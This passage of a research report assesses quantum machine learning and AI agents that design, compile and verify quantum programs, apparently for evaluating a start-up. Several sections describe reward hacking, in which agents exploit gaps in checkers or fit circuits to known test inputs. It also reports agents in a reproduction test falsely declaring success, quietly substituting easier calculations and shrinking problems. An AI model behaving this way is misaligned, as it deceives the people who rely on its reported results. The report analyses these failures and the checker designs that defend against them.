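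The large shift matters because measurements are random, so an average over 1,000 runs can easily be off by 0.03. If the software compared two angles only 0.02 apart, the outputs in this example would differ by at most 0.02, and the random error would hide the difference. With the parameter-shift rule, the two outputs can differ by as much as 2.

However, every angle needs two extra circuits, so a model with 100 angles and 1,000 runs per circuit takes 200,000 runs for one update on one example. Ordinary neural networks use backpropagation, which finds the slopes for all the weights in roughly the time it takes to evaluate the network a few times.

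### Barren plateaus

More seriously, the slopes themselves can shrink exponentially as the circuit grows, creating a flat region that researchers call a barren plateau.

A simple case has n qubits, each with its own rotation angle. The software measures all of them and multiplies the results, so the output is

f = cos θ₁ × cos θ₂ × … × cos θₙ.

The slope with respect to θ₁ is −sin θ₁ × cos θ₂ × … × cos θₙ. For random angles, sin² and cos² both average 1/2, so the squared slope averages 1/2ⁿ and a typical slope is about 2^(−n/2). The random error after S runs is about 1/√S, so detecting the slope takes about 2ⁿ runs.

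| Qubits | Typical slope | Runs to detect it | Time at 10 microseconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 1,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| 30 | 0.00003 | 1 billion | 3 hours |
| 50 | 0.00000003 | 10¹⁵ | over 350 years |

Measuring only the first qubit removes the plateau, because the output is then cos θ₁ however many qubits the machine has. But an ordinary computer can also calculate cos θ₁, without simulating the other 49 qubits.

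Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023) argue in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* that ordinary computers can also simulate most of the circuits proved to be free of barren plateaus. A circuit's output measures the overlap between the input state and the measurement carried backwards through the circuit. For n qubits, both lie in a space whose dimension grows as 4ⁿ, so their overlap is usually tiny. A circuit avoids the plateau if the measurement carried backwards stays in a small part of that space, and an ordinary computer can then do the calculation in that part.

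In a line of 1,024 qubits with 10 layers of gates between neighbours, for example, the result for one qubit depends on at most 20 qubits, including itself, because each layer adds no more than two. If the input state is simple, a laptop can handle the million or so amplitudes involved. If the input is complicated, someone may need a quantum computer to measure it first, but can then train the circuit entirely on an ordinary computer. Cerezo and colleagues stress that the measurement stage could still give a quantum advantage.

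They don't prove that every trainable circuit is easy to simulate, and they construct an artificial exception. A classical method can also be efficient in theory but need too much computation in practice. The most practical way around this problem is probably a "warm start", which starts training from angles that are already nearly right, so the flatness elsewhere doesn't matter.

A 2023 paper by Wang, Zhu Chenghong and two colleagues limits that hope. They studied circuits trained to reproduce an unknown quantum state and proved that, even from a good starting point, the chance of avoiding local minima falls exponentially with the number of qubits once the error is below a certain threshold. In a local minimum every small change makes the result worse, so training stops there even if much better angles exist. Adding layers of gates helps only polynomially. The theorem assumes that nothing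 is known about the target except its closeness to the starting state, so it might not apply to a problem with more known structure.

Another approach avoids training the circuit by using the quantum computer only to estimate how similar two inputs are. Ordinary software then learns from those similarities. Chen and colleagues give the usual measure, the squared overlap |⟨φ(x)|φ(x′)⟩|² of the two encoded states. A data set of 10,000 examples has about 50 million pairs to compare. The overlaps can also be close to zero. With 50 random features, each encoded as an angle on its own qubit, they average 2⁻⁵⁰, so nearly every pair looks equally dissimilar.

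Encoding data into quantum states can cause problems before any learning starts. Wang and three colleagues showed in 2022 that for common encoding circuits, the average encoded state approaches pure noise exponentially fast as the circuit gets deeper. Two classes of data then become hard to tell apart, however they are processed afterwards.

### Loading the data

Encoding one feature per qubit takes too many qubits for large data sets. A more compact method stores N numbers in the amplitudes of log₂N qubits, so 30 qubits can hold about a billion numbers. Many proposed quantum speed-ups for linear algebra rely on this method.

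But each gate has only a few adjustable values, so preparing a billion arbitrary amplitudes takes on the order of a billion gates. At one gate per microsecond, that is about 17 minutes. Measurement destroys the state, so the next run has to load the data again. More qubits can shorten the loading time by allowing gates to run in parallel, but they don't reduce the total work. An algorithm that needs only log N steps after loading loses its exponential advantage if loading takes N steps.

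One proposed solution is quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would let a program look up many stored items in superposition. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ordinary processors needed to keep such a memory running could often solve the original problem themselves.

### When classical algorithms catch up

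Some quantum speed-ups have turned out to depend on an unfair comparison, even when the time needed to load data is ignored. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products that seemed exponentially faster than any classical one. It assumed the data was stored in a structure from which a quantum computer could quickly prepare quantum states. In 2018 Ewin Tang showed that the same structure lets an ordinary computer pick entries at random with probability proportional to their squares, and that this is enough to recommend products almost as well.

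For example, a program can estimate the product of two long lists, x·y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …, by sampling. It repeatedly picks an entry i with probability xᵢ²/‖x‖², where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries in x, and records yᵢ‖x‖²/xᵢ. The average of these records estimates x·y.

For x = (3, 4) and y = (1, 2), the squares of x's entries add up to 25. The program picks the first entry 36% of the time and records 8.33, and picks the second 64% of the time and records 12.5. The average is 0.36 × 8.33 + 0.64 × 12.5 = 11, which equals 3 × 1 + 4 × 2. The number of picks needed depends on the accuracy the user wants relative to the lengths of the two vectors. It doesn't grow with the number of entries, so a list of a billion numbers may need no more picks than a list of a thousand.

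Later work extended this to other machine-learning tasks, mostly those where a few patterns explain most of the data. The classical versions can still be polynomially slower than the quantum ones, sometimes by a lot. No known classical method matches the quantum one in general for large systems of equations that are sparse (nearly all the coefficients are zero) and don't reduce to a few patterns.

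### Where the advantage is proven

Some learning problems have a proven quantum advantage. Some of these are classification tasks built around a problem that quantum computers are known to solve, such as the discrete logarithm from cryptography. The labels look random to an ordinary computer, assuming that discrete logarithms are hard for it to compute. No business is known to have data like this.

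The evidence that quantum computers can improve machine learning is much better when the data are quantum states. Learning certain properties of an n-qubit state takes exponentially many copies if they are measured one at a time, but far fewer if a quantum computer stores two copies and measures them together. A team at Google, Caltech and other institutions demonstrated this on up to 40 superconducting qubits in 2022. A laboratory with quantum sensors could benefit from the method, but a bank's prices and a hospital's records are classical data.

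### A generative model on 68 qubits

Generative models learn from examples to produce new ones, as image generators and language models do. *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2025) presents quantum generative models that are easy to train but hard to simulate on a classical computer.

This doesn't contradict Cerezo and colleagues, because ordinary computers can do the training efficiently and a quantum computer is needed only afterwards, to draw samples from the trained model. The proof that ordinary computers can't do this sampling relies on widely believed conjectures about computational difficulty.

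The team used a Google chip to run circuits of depth 12 on up to 68 qubits. The largest is equivalent to a much wider, shallower circuit with 68 × 12 = 816 qubits, hence the paper's figure of 816 "shallow qubits". For comparison, they trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees. The classical models kept up at small sizes but fell well behind as the circuits grew.

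The comparison gives the quantum model an advantage because Huang and colleagues generated the training data from a quantum circuit of the same family. Their model only had to find the circuit's angles, while the classical models had to learn the whole pattern from strings of bits. They also say that classical computers can probably still simulate a shallow circuit of 816 qubits, perhaps with tensor networks.

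To get beyond that, they turned to an earlier Google experiment with 67 physical qubits, which had already produced samples too hard for classical simulation. In the new form, its circuits would have 34,304 shallow qubits. About a million training samples would be enough to learn the angles to the accuracy of current gates. They estimate that the Frontier supercomputer would do worse even after running for 18,000 years. This is good evidence that a model can be both trainable and beyond the reach of classical computers. But nobody trained a model on a 34,304-qubit machine, and the samples have no known use. The team acknowledges that finding real data suited to such models is still an open problem.

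A second result in the same work is closer to the company's compiler plans. Some long circuits have a much shorter equivalent. Huang and colleagues prove that no efficient classical compiler can always find one, even when one is certain to exist, unless ordinary computers can efficiently solve everything quantum computers can. Their quantum method splits the circuit into small overlapping pieces, learns each one and joins them with helper qubits. This also avoids most local minima. They tested the method with 20 system qubits and 20 helper qubits, on a simulation in which they had hidden a short form.

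### Large data sets on few qubits

The most important recent response to the data-loading problem comes from Zhao and colleagues, a team that includes researchers at Google and the quantum computing company Oratomic. Their method, quantum oracle sketching, reads one random sample at a time, slightly rotates the phase of the matching part of the quantum state, and discards the sample, so it never stores the data set. After enough samples, the small rotations add up to the operation that a quantum algorithm needs to look up the data.

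The method needs on the order of NQ²/ε samples, where N is the number of possible items, Q is the number of lookups and ε is the total error. Zhao and colleagues prove that it can classify data with D features using a number of qubits that grows only as a power of log D. A classical machine that reads the same number of samples needs memory that grows almost in proportion to D. This proof doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture about computational difficulty.

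The guarantees hold only if each item has mostly zero entries, the equations are not too sensitive to small errors, and the item to classify lies clearly on one side of the boundary. The classical memory limit comes from specially built hard cases, so a classical program designed for one particular data set might need much less memory.

Zhao and colleagues then estimated how much memory the method would save in analyzing film reviews and gene activity in single blood cells. With fewer than 60 logical qubits, it matched classical streaming algorithms that stored about 10,000 times as many numbers, and algorithms that kept the full data and stored about a million times as many. These estimates come from numerical simulations and the method's mathematical guarantees, and nobody has run the full circuits.

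This is an advantage in memory, which is usually cheap. The 50,000 film reviews in the standard collection fit easily on a laptop, whereas 60 logical qubits would take more than 50,000 physical qubits, at 881 each. A classical computer with enough memory for the data needs a comparable number of steps and may well finish sooner because its gates are faster. For a million items, 100 lookups and an error of 0.1, the formula gives around 10¹¹ samples, ignoring constant factors. At 10 microseconds each, they would take more than 11 days. The method looks most promising for data streams too large to store, such as those from particle colliders.

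*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) examines what quantum oracle sketching would require on current machines. The original method has to feed new samples into a quantum program while it runs, which most cloud services don't allow. Markidis therefore collected the samples first and compiled them into a fixed circuit, which gives up the proven memory advantage.

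In a noiseless simulation, the program tried to match each of 32 DNA sequences to a relative. It found a correct match 99% of the time, using about half as many samples as there were short stretches of DNA in the data. However, the circuits needed many gates. For a smaller data set on only nine qubits, 1,024 samples required about 1.04 million CNOT gates. Merging repeated samples reduced this to 398,000. Even then, at 99.9% fidelity per gate, the chance of a run without errors would be about 1 in 10¹⁷³.

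Those gate counts reflect the compiler more than the method. A known construction builds any operation of this type on nine qubits from at most 510 CNOTs, if every pair of qubits can interact, and about 60% of runs would then be free of errors. But the number of CNOTs roughly doubles with every added qubit and reaches about a million at 20 qubits, so loading would again require a large number of gates.

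### Large language models and Oracle's data centre

None of this offers a practical way to train or run today's large language models faster. A quantum model with a billion angles would need two billion circuits per update under the parameter-shift rule. At 1,000 runs per circuit and 10 microseconds per run, one update on one example would take about 230 days. Many language models have hundreds of times as many weights.

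Using a quantum computer for only the matrix multiplications wouldn't help either. A layer might turn one list of 4,096 numbers into another. The new list fits into 12 qubits, but the next layer needs all the numbers, and reading them out with an overall error of 1% takes roughly 40 million runs. At 10 microseconds per run, that is about seven minutes, even if loading the matrix takes no time. An AI processor does the same multiplication in well under a millisecond.

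In 2022 Wang and two colleagues also designed a quantum version of self-attention, the mechanism that language models use to relate words to one another. In simulations on short texts such as product reviews, their version beat an earlier quantum method and a simple classical self-attention network. The classical network was a weak baseline, because much larger pretrained language models were already available.

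Quantum computers could more plausibly help AI by supplying data. A machine that calculates molecular energies accurately could produce a training set for an ordinary neural network, which could then quickly make predictions for many other molecules without further quantum calculations. Speed is an obstacle here, as it is in drug design. At four days per energy, as for FeMoco, one machine would take about 110 years to produce 10,000 training examples, though simpler molecules would take less time.

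On 11 August 2026, Oracle (2026) and Quantinuum announced that they would install a Helios quantum computer in one of Oracle's AI data centres in the United States and offer it as a cloud service. They plan to "explore" combining quantum computing with AI and list AI among the possible applications, but they don't say that Helios will train or run language models. According to The Next Web's *Oracle is putting a Quantinuum quantum computer inside its own data centre*, the companies disclosed no financial terms, launch customer or firm date.

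The announcement also says that Helios draws less than 1% of the power of a leading supercomputer, about 60 kilowatts compared with 16 to 39 megawatts. The Helios figure excludes air conditioning. More importantly, the energy needed for a task also depends on how long the machine runs. If both machines could do the same job, Helios would use less energy than a 16-megawatt supercomputer only if it took less than about 270 times as long.

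Guerrero (2026) reports in *Oracle lanza pruebas de computación cuántica con Helios de Quantinuum* that Oracle had opened registration for a free quantum computing trial by late October. Helios was not yet in the data centre, so participants would use Quantinuum's machines and simulators remotely. Oracle sees possible uses for quantum optimisation and sampling in AI but has given no results showing an improvement over ordinary methods. Applicants must name the problem they want to study, the classical method they will compare against and the results they will measure.

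## AI that designs, compiles and checks quantum programs

The third part of PhanCode Transition's plan is to use AI to build quantum software, which has produced much stronger results than using quantum computers to improve AI. The company wants agents to handle every step: modelling the customer's problem, generating an algorithm, compiling it, estimating the resources, calling the hardware and verifying the result.

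Agents can already attempt all six steps. Whether a customer can rely on the output depends largely on whether ordinary software can check it.

### Which steps software can check

| Step | What software can check exactly | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the problem | Whether two formal versions of a small problem have the same best answer | Whether the formula describes what the customer wants |
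| Generating an algorithm | Small circuits, and large ones built only from certain gates | Most other large circuits |
| Compiling | Whether the result runs every gate and obeys the machine's rules | For large programs, whether a better result exists |
| Estimating resources | The number of qubits and gates in a finished circuit | The error rates and speed of a future machine |
| Calling the hardware | Whether the right job ran with the right settings | Exactly how noise changed the output |
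| Verifying the result | The cost of a proposed answer to an optimisation problem | Most results that ordinary computers can't calculate |

A mistake at the first step can pass every later check. Suppose the bank that wants 50 investments also allows no more than five from the same industry, and the agent leaves this rule out. Even if the compiler then worked perfectly, the answer would be useless, and only someone who knows the bank's rules would notice.

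*EL AGENTE CUÁNTICO* (Gustin, Mantilla Calderón et al., 2026) describes a system that covers several of these steps for simulations in physics and chemistry. A central agent passes work to six others, each responsible for one quantum software package. They look up the documentation, write code and run it. In one test, the team asked for the energy of a hydrogen molecule at different bond lengths, named the quantum method to use and requested a comparison with the exact energies. The system chose the form of the circuit, ran the calculation and plotted both sets of energies, which agreed closely. The comparison was possible because an ordinary computer can calculate the exact energy of such a small molecule. The agents would have no exact answer to compare with for a molecule that needs a quantum computer.

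### How an agent improves a program

Agents can work in a loop when an exact check exists, as with the four-qubit circuit from the compiler example. The circuit has gates on the pairs A–B, C–D, B–C and A–D, and the chip has its qubits in a line.

1. **Propose.** The agent writes a program that produces a starting order for the qubits and a sequence of gates and SWAPs.
2. **Check.** Fixed software replays the sequence. It confirms that each gate acts on neighbours and that all four gates run exactly once.
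3. **Score.** If the sequence is valid, the software counts the SWAPs.
4. **Revise.** The agent changes its program and tries again, and the loop keeps only the improvements.

The agent might start with the order A-B-C-D and score two SWAPs, then find A-B-D-C and score one. If it proposes a sequence with no SWAPs that leaves out the gate A–D, the checker rejects the sequence as incomplete. A checker that tested only whether gates act on neighbours would give this false solution the best score.

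Researchers call this reward hacking. A search that tries many programs tends to find any gap in the checker, whether or not anyone intended it. But if the checker is sound, people can use the result without trusting the agent or understanding its program.

No efficient checker exists for quantum circuits in general. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical limit for checking arbitrary circuits on an ordinary computer at roughly 40 qubits. Khattar and Rubin's team at Google Quantum AI and a team at Phasecraft published different ways around this limit a day apart in October 2026.

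### Google's randomly tested circuits

Google's method builds on a competition about code-breaking. In March 2026, researchers estimated the resources a quantum computer would need to break a widely used form of elliptic-curve encryption. They withheld their circuits for security reasons but released the software that tested them. The organisers of a public contest called ECDSA.fail then used this software to score circuits for the most important part of the calculation. More than 100 people took part, most of them without a background in quantum computing. Using AI coding agents, they cut the number of Toffoli gates by roughly half.

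This worked because the circuits belong to a restricted family that Khattar and colleagues call kickmix circuits. Their gates flip bits or change phases, but never turn one input into a combination of several. A simulator therefore needs only one bit per qubit and one phase to follow an input. The full quantum algorithm feeds in a combination of inputs, but the circuit treats each one separately. Google's simulator ran a circuit of 86 million gates on 102,400 inputs in 150 seconds on one processor core.

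The method can test some circuits on every possible input, but others have too many inputs to test them all, so the software picks inputs at random. An agent that knew the inputs in advance could write a circuit that works only on those. Crichigno and Flammia, the Phasecraft researchers, report that some circuits in ECDSA.fail were fitted to the inputs used to test them.

Google's software makes this harder by calculating the test inputs from the submitted circuit. It runs the circuit's file through a hash function, which produces a number that changes unpredictably if even one byte of the file changes, and uses that number to generate the inputs. A contestant could still keep adding useless gates until they got easy inputs, so the organisers mix in a secret value to prevent this.

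On each input, the circuit has to produce the right bits and the right phase. It also has to return its helper qubits to 0, because information left in them can spoil the interference that the algorithm depends on. In tests where the circuit discards a helper qubit that is still 1 without the necessary correction, the simulator randomly reverses the sign of the output, so the circuit fails about half of those tests.

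A circuit that fails on more than 0.1% of inputs has less than a 1 in 10³⁸ chance of passing all 102,400 tests. But the error can be larger when inputs are combined. If a fraction ε of inputs fail, the probability of a later measurement result can be wrong by up to 2√ε, or about 6 percentage points when ε is 0.1%. The guarantee also requires the tests to draw inputs with the same probabilities as the real algorithm.

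Khattar and colleagues chose three calculations that account for much of the cost of larger quantum algorithms:

| Calculation | Use | Published starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse square roots | Forces between electrons, for example in fusion research | 260 qubits, 7,735 Toffoli gates |
| Decoding errors in a Reed–Solomon code | Decoded quantum interferometry, an optimisation method | 1,893 qubits, 5.7 million Toffoli gates |
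| Table lookups and rotations | The energy of FeMoco | Lookup circuits of up to 128 qubits each |

For the first calculation, the software tests all 3,133,452 possible inputs 64 times each. It can't test all of the third calculation this way because some parts of the algorithm are not kickmix circuits. It uses formulas to estimate the computing resources those parts need. Minimum values for two quantities stop contestants from getting a low score with an unrealistic description of the molecule.

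Better algorithms and circuits have also reduced the estimated resources needed for FeMoco. The 2021 estimate was about 4 million physical qubits and just under four days. Khattar and colleagues cite their own more recent estimate of about 200,000 qubits and less than a day.

Google's agents have found "significant improvements" on all three starting points, but the team hasn't said how large they are. It has published only hashes of its solutions and will release the circuits after a public competition with $150,000 in prizes. The hashes will let others confirm that Google had these solutions in October. For now, the halving in ECDSA.fail is the best measure of what the method can achieve.

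### Phasecraft's exact checkers

In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, Crichigno and Flammia (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's Claude models compete to solve three problems. They chose problems for which software can decide exactly whether a solution is valid, without random tests.

The first problem is to represent electrons on a grid with qubits. The score is the number of qubits each term of the simulation acts on, summed over all terms, because terms that involve fewer qubits usually need fewer gates. The second problem is to bring every interacting pair of qubits together on a square chip with as few SWAPs as possible. The third is to build a type of circuit from single-qubit rotations and as few CNOTs as possible.

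| Problem | Largest size | Standard method | Best agent result | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representing electrons | 225 sites | 17,025 | 10,749 | 37% |
| Routing on a chip | 64 qubits | 2,016 SWAPs | About 540 SWAPs | 73% |
| Building circuits | 8 qubits | 73 CNOTs | 25 CNOTs | 66% |

These percentages depend heavily on which method the agents are compared with. For the electrons, a better standard method already scored 12,020, so the agents improved on it by about 11%. For routing, the standard method uses 2,016 SWAPs whichever qubits need to interact. A simple rule based on those interactions beat it in every case tested, before the agents started. For building circuits, the comparison was also with a basic method, which doesn't share work between terms.

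Crichigno and Flammia acknowledge these weaknesses, but some of their evidence is stronger. An exhaustive search showed that the agents' CNOT circuits were the best possible for up to four qubits. In routing, the best program matched the known optimum on three small problems. Nobody knows how close it came to the optimum on the 64-qubit chip, where its circuits took more time steps than the standard method's because the score counted only SWAPs.

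Some of the agents' ideas are easy to reuse. One agent found that a valid routing is also valid when read backwards, with the same number of SWAPs, so it could apply its existing method for improving the end of a route to the beginning. The agents left notes with their programs, and later agents built on them.

The team's method for building checkers may be the most useful part of the work for a company like PhanCode Transition. An agent and a researcher write each checker together. Before anyone tries to solve the problem, the checker must handle a case with a known answer, reject deliberately broken solutions and, where possible, reproduce published results. The team then freezes it.

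This process found serious mistakes in the checkers. One left out some of the terms in the electron simulation. Another compared only a circuit's phases and ignored its output bits, so it would have accepted incomplete circuits that used about half the resources a complete one needs. The tests also revealed an error in the literature. The lowest score for a 3-by-3 grid with one standard encoding is 201, not the published 237. Nobody found an accepted solution that exploited a flaw in the final checkers, but the system didn't record rejected solutions, so it is unclear how often agents tried.

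### Agents that convert one hard problem into another

The work closest to PhanCode Transition's agent platform is *Problem Reductions at Scale* (Pan, An and Liu, 2026), published in April. Its corresponding author, Liu Jinguo, is one of the company's chief scientists, but he published it under his Hong Kong University of Science and Technology affiliation, and none of the company's other named leaders is an author. It is therefore the work of Liu's academic group, though the company could build on the software because it is open source.

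A reduction converts one problem into another, so that software for the second can solve the first. The five-site mast problem, for example, becomes an integer linear program if each pair of neighbouring sites gets a rule such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. Commercial solvers accept this form, but a quantum annealer needs the rules expressed as penalties in a cost function.

Textbooks describe hundreds of reductions, but turning them into reliable code is slow. The largest earlier library that could chain them together covered fewer than 20 problem types. In about three months, Pan, An and Liu used coding agents to build one with 190 problem types and 265 conversion rules, in more than 170,000 lines of code. The team chose Rust, a programming language none of the library's maintainers had used before, partly because Rust's strict error messages help agents correct their code. The library can convert 129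 of the 190 problem types into integer linear programs and 138 into the form that quantum annealers use.

The main automatic check is a round trip. The software converts a small problem, solves the converted version and converts the answer back, then compares that answer with a direct solution of the original. In the mast example, both methods should give three masts, at sites 1, 3 and 5.

But a small example can miss an error. If a faulty rule dropped the conflict between sites 4 and 5, the best answer to the converted problem would still have three masts. The test would then pass if the solver happened to choose sites 1, 3 and 5. The choice of test examples therefore matters a great deal, and the team leaves it to people, who also decide which reductions to add, verify the reasoning behind them and approve the final code.

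The team's reasons for this division of labour are partly out of date. They wrote in April that research-level mathematics was still largely beyond language models, but AI has since helped to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Agents could probably take over more of the verification now, especially if they produced proofs that a computer can check.

Agents also tested the library by acting as new users who had seen only the documentation. They found about 50 faults that the ordinary tests had missed.

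In a small experiment, the team asked Claude Opus 4.7 to split 150 employees into two groups to maximise a score for pairs in different groups. They ran ten versions of the problem with the library, web access, both or neither. With neither, the model matched the best result of the four set-ups in seven cases. With the library alone, it did so in all ten, and the average solving time fell from 37 to 13 seconds, although the model processed almost twice as much text. This is encouraging, but the experiment covered only one type of problem, and nobody proved that the best results were optimal.

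In every run with the library, the model chose simulated annealing on an ordinary computer. That was probably the right choice. A platform that gave such advice would be useful to customers, but it would also send much of their work away from quantum hardware.

### Compilers that language models write

A language model can write a compiler that then runs without the model, or it can compile each program itself.

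In *Efficient LLM-Generated Shuttling Compilers for Complex Trapped-Ion Architectures*, Kreppel, Salkhordeh and colleagues (2026) tried the first approach, using Claude Opus 4.7 to write compilers that plan how ions move through a trap. They compared these with existing hand-written compilers on a common set of circuits with up to 50 qubits. In the best cases, the model's compilers needed 72% fewer time steps for ions in a line and 43% fewer for a trap with junctions. The baselines for the two layouts didn't include S-SYNC, the compiler by Zhu Chenghong, Wang Xin and their colleagues.

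Kreppel and colleagues gave the model a complete algorithm, based on the hand-written compilers, because it had failed to produce a working compiler without one in early tests. The model then wrote the code and found ways to improve it, while software that the model couldn't change checked every schedule. The traps in the study had only one place to run gates, which makes them simpler than a machine like Helios.

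Even so, the team estimates that the model cuts the time needed to write a compiler for a new layout from several months by hand to a few days. That weakens one of the main objections to PhanCode Transition's cross-platform plan, the cost of writing and maintaining separate software for every machine, though it helps competitors just as much.

In *Qubrio* (2026), Ruan, Cui and colleagues took the second approach for neutral atoms. The team includes researchers at QuEra, Liu's former employer. One agent decides where to place the atoms, another plans their movements and a third improves the schedule. A checker identifies which atoms would collide or cross and at which step, so the agents can repair that part instead of starting again.

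In simulations, programs from Qubrio ran 4.7 times as fast on average as those from PowerMove, a leading compiler by some of the same researchers, and were 1.3 times as likely to finish without an error. The second average leaves out a 63-qubit Fourier transform, whose chance of success rose from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻⁸, still far too low to be useful. With GPT-5.4, the best of the three models tested, Qubrio's programs ran about 11 times as fast as PowerMove's for regular circuits but only twice as fast for irregular ones.

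Much of the gain came from moving atoms in convoys. The model sometimes sent an atom on a detour so that it could travel in step with others. When the researchers added this idea to PowerMove, without using a language model, they got 38% of the reduction in running time. They also replaced the agents with simulated annealing, an ordinary search method. It did worse even with 10,000 times as many attempts, which suggests that the model did more than make many guesses.

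Without the checker, the agents produced no valid schedule for two of four test circuits. Compiling a 60-qubit circuit with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 costs up to $0.59 per stage, so a program with 100 stages would cost up to $59. That is about the price of six typical runs on a neutral-atom machine, which Ruan and colleagues assume cost $10 each. This is acceptable for a program that a customer will run many times, but expensive for one that changes every day.

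### Decoders that learn from errors

AI can also do the decoding in an error-corrected quantum computer. Conventional decoders use a model of the likely errors, while a learned decoder is a neural network trained on examples.

Most training examples come from simulations. The software adds random errors to a simulated logical qubit, records the check results and notes whether the logical qubit ended up flipped. The network receives only the check results and estimates the probability of a flip. Training adjusts its weights to make these estimates as accurate as possible. Engineers can then continue training with data from a real chip to adapt the network to that chip's faults.

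*A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (Senior, Edlich and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading example, Google's AlphaQubit 2. For every check, the network keeps a summary of past results and updates it as new ones arrive. It also shares information between checks, because one error can affect several of them. In simulations, its accuracy was close to that of the best slow decoders up to distance 23. On real data from Google's Willow chip, it was more accurate than Libra, one of the strongest conventional decoders.

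Accuracy is only one requirement for a decoder. *TCBP-JOBS* (2026) distinguishes it from throughput, the rate at which a decoder processes check results, and latency, the time the machine waits for an answer. A decoder can process check results as fast as the machine produces them and still make the machine wait for each answer.

A smaller version of AlphaQubit 2 processes each cycle in under a microsecond up to distance 11, fast enough for superconducting chips. At that distance, its error rate is about twice that of the full version. But its latency can reach 500 microseconds. The program in the earlier resource estimate had a million T gates and took 100 seconds. If each T gate had to wait 500 microseconds in turn, the program would take another 500 seconds. The program also needed distance 21, well beyond what the smaller version can handle in real time.

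Much lower latency is possible for small codes. *Real-time Surface-Code Error Correction Using an FPGA-based Neural-Network Decoder* (2026) describes a neural network on a reprogrammable chip that decodes a distance-3 code in 124 nanoseconds. The full loop, from reading the qubits to sending a correction, takes 550 nanoseconds. The team ran the decoder live on a superconducting processor.

Conventional decoders are competitive too. *Hierarchical Decoding for Quantum Error Correction* (2026) lists a real-time decoder that kept up with Willow for a million cycles at distance 5 and returned its result 63 microseconds after the last cycle. An Nvidia system took 67 microseconds for a different code with eight logical qubits. These times are hard to compare because the codes differ and some figures exclude data-transfer time.

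Speed is much less of a problem on ion and atom machines, where a cycle takes a millisecond or more. Ye, Maksymov and Delfosse (2026), in *Real-time decoder for a MegaQuOp quantum computer using a single CPU*, show that one ordinary processor could decode programs with up to 408 logical qubits and up to a million T gates. Even at the higher of their two error rates, decoding would lengthen the programs by less than 12%. All three work for IonQ, which builds ion machines. Their decoder uses no neural network.

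The remaining reason to use AI on such machines is accuracy. Lavasani and colleagues obtained their low error rates on Helios by decoding the data after the experiment, with a highly accurate search method that is generally too slow for real-time use. The full version of AlphaQubit 2 takes less than 100 microseconds per cycle and would be fast enough, but someone would have to train it for the machine and the code. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) notes that training takes more resources as codes grow, and that learned decoders don't transfer well between kinds of noise.

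*Rethink the Role of Neural Decoders in Quantum Error Correction* (Yan, Li and Du, 2026) compared five types of neural network on codes up to distance 9 and found that the amount of training data affected accuracy more than the network's complexity. Anyone can simulate more data, but measurements from a real chip normally have to come from its owner.

### Error-correcting codes found by AI

Agents can search for new codes in the same kind of loop they use for circuits. Ordinary software can calculate exactly how many logical qubits a proposed code stores. It can also simulate the error checks efficiently, even for hundreds of qubits, because the checks use only Clifford gates. Calculating a large code's distance exactly is much harder, so a search usually relies partly on estimates.

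*OmniQEC* (2026) describes a system in which language models propose codes, design the circuits for their checks and test them with a decoder. With a budget of 240 physical qubits, it found a code that outperformed IBM's gross code, which uses 288 in its standard form. The next step is to test the new code on a real machine, where the wiring may be difficult.

Earlier work mostly used AI to search for individual codes of a fixed size. *Large-Language-Model Discovery of Quantum LDPC Codes through Structured Concept Evolution* (2026) uses language models to develop general constructions that can also produce larger codes. Useful programs will need much larger codes than current machines can run.

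### Where agents are less reliable

The results are weaker when no exact checker is available. In *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 59 published papers and asked them to reproduce a result from each. The agents had to work out the method, write the code and run it. Another agent compared the outcome with the published figure, and experts examined unclear cases.

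The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, succeeded on about 93% of the papers, and the worst on 19%. Common failures were declaring success without comparing the result with the paper, substituting a less demanding calculation, and shrinking the problem without saying so. A checker that kept the problem fixed and tested the answer would catch all of these.

Some of the papers were also flawed. Of the 60 studies the team originally chose, 18 had missing details, errors or contradictions between text, code and results. The experts could resolve all but one of these cases. An agent that builds a customer's program from published methods will run into the same problems, often without an expert to correct them.

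New quantum algorithms are especially hard to test. An ordinary computer can simulate a general circuit of 20 or 30 qubits, but good results at that size may not carry over to larger ones. For example, an agent that tested only a small version of a circuit could find the slopes easily and think the method worked, missing a barren plateau that appears in larger versions.

Benchmark scores also go out of date quickly. In the reproduction test, Opus 5 scored about 85%, eight points below Opus 5.5. Kreppel and colleagues repeated their work with the newer Claude Fable 5, whose compilers beat the hand-written ones more often on the largest circuits. A start-up that advertises an advantage over general models would have to measure it again after every major model release.

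### What a specialist can add to a general model

General models from the large AI laboratories already do research-level work in quantum theory and software. Phasecraft's agents ran on Claude, and so did the agent that wrote Kreppel's compilers, without any special training. ECDSA.fail showed that people with little knowledge of quantum computing can use such models to improve circuits designed by experts. PhanCode Transition is therefore unlikely to succeed just by having a better language model, and a seed round could not pay for one.

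PhanCode Transition's best opportunity may be building checkers. Crichigno and Flammia argue that as agents get better at searching, the hard part becomes stating the problem completely and building a checker that the agents can't fool. This takes people who know which conditions matter and which published figures look wrong. Liu's library and the compiler papers by Zhu and Wang are good evidence that the team has such people.

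Experience with quantum software can also make a cheaper model more useful. Du and colleagues' system, Residual Agents, stores expert-approved lessons from failed attempts. It raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score from 68% to about 85%, at $5.60 per task, while Opus 5 reached the same score for $16. The system had learned from five of the 59 tasks, but it solved 13 that the model had failed without it, so at least eight of those were new to it. A company wanting to offer a "domestic" product could use this approach with Chinese models.

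Customers may also pay for integration. They need software that sends jobs to different machines, keeps records, handles failures and compares the results with those from classical methods. A general model can write much of this code, but many companies would rather have a supplier that maintains it and takes responsibility when it breaks.

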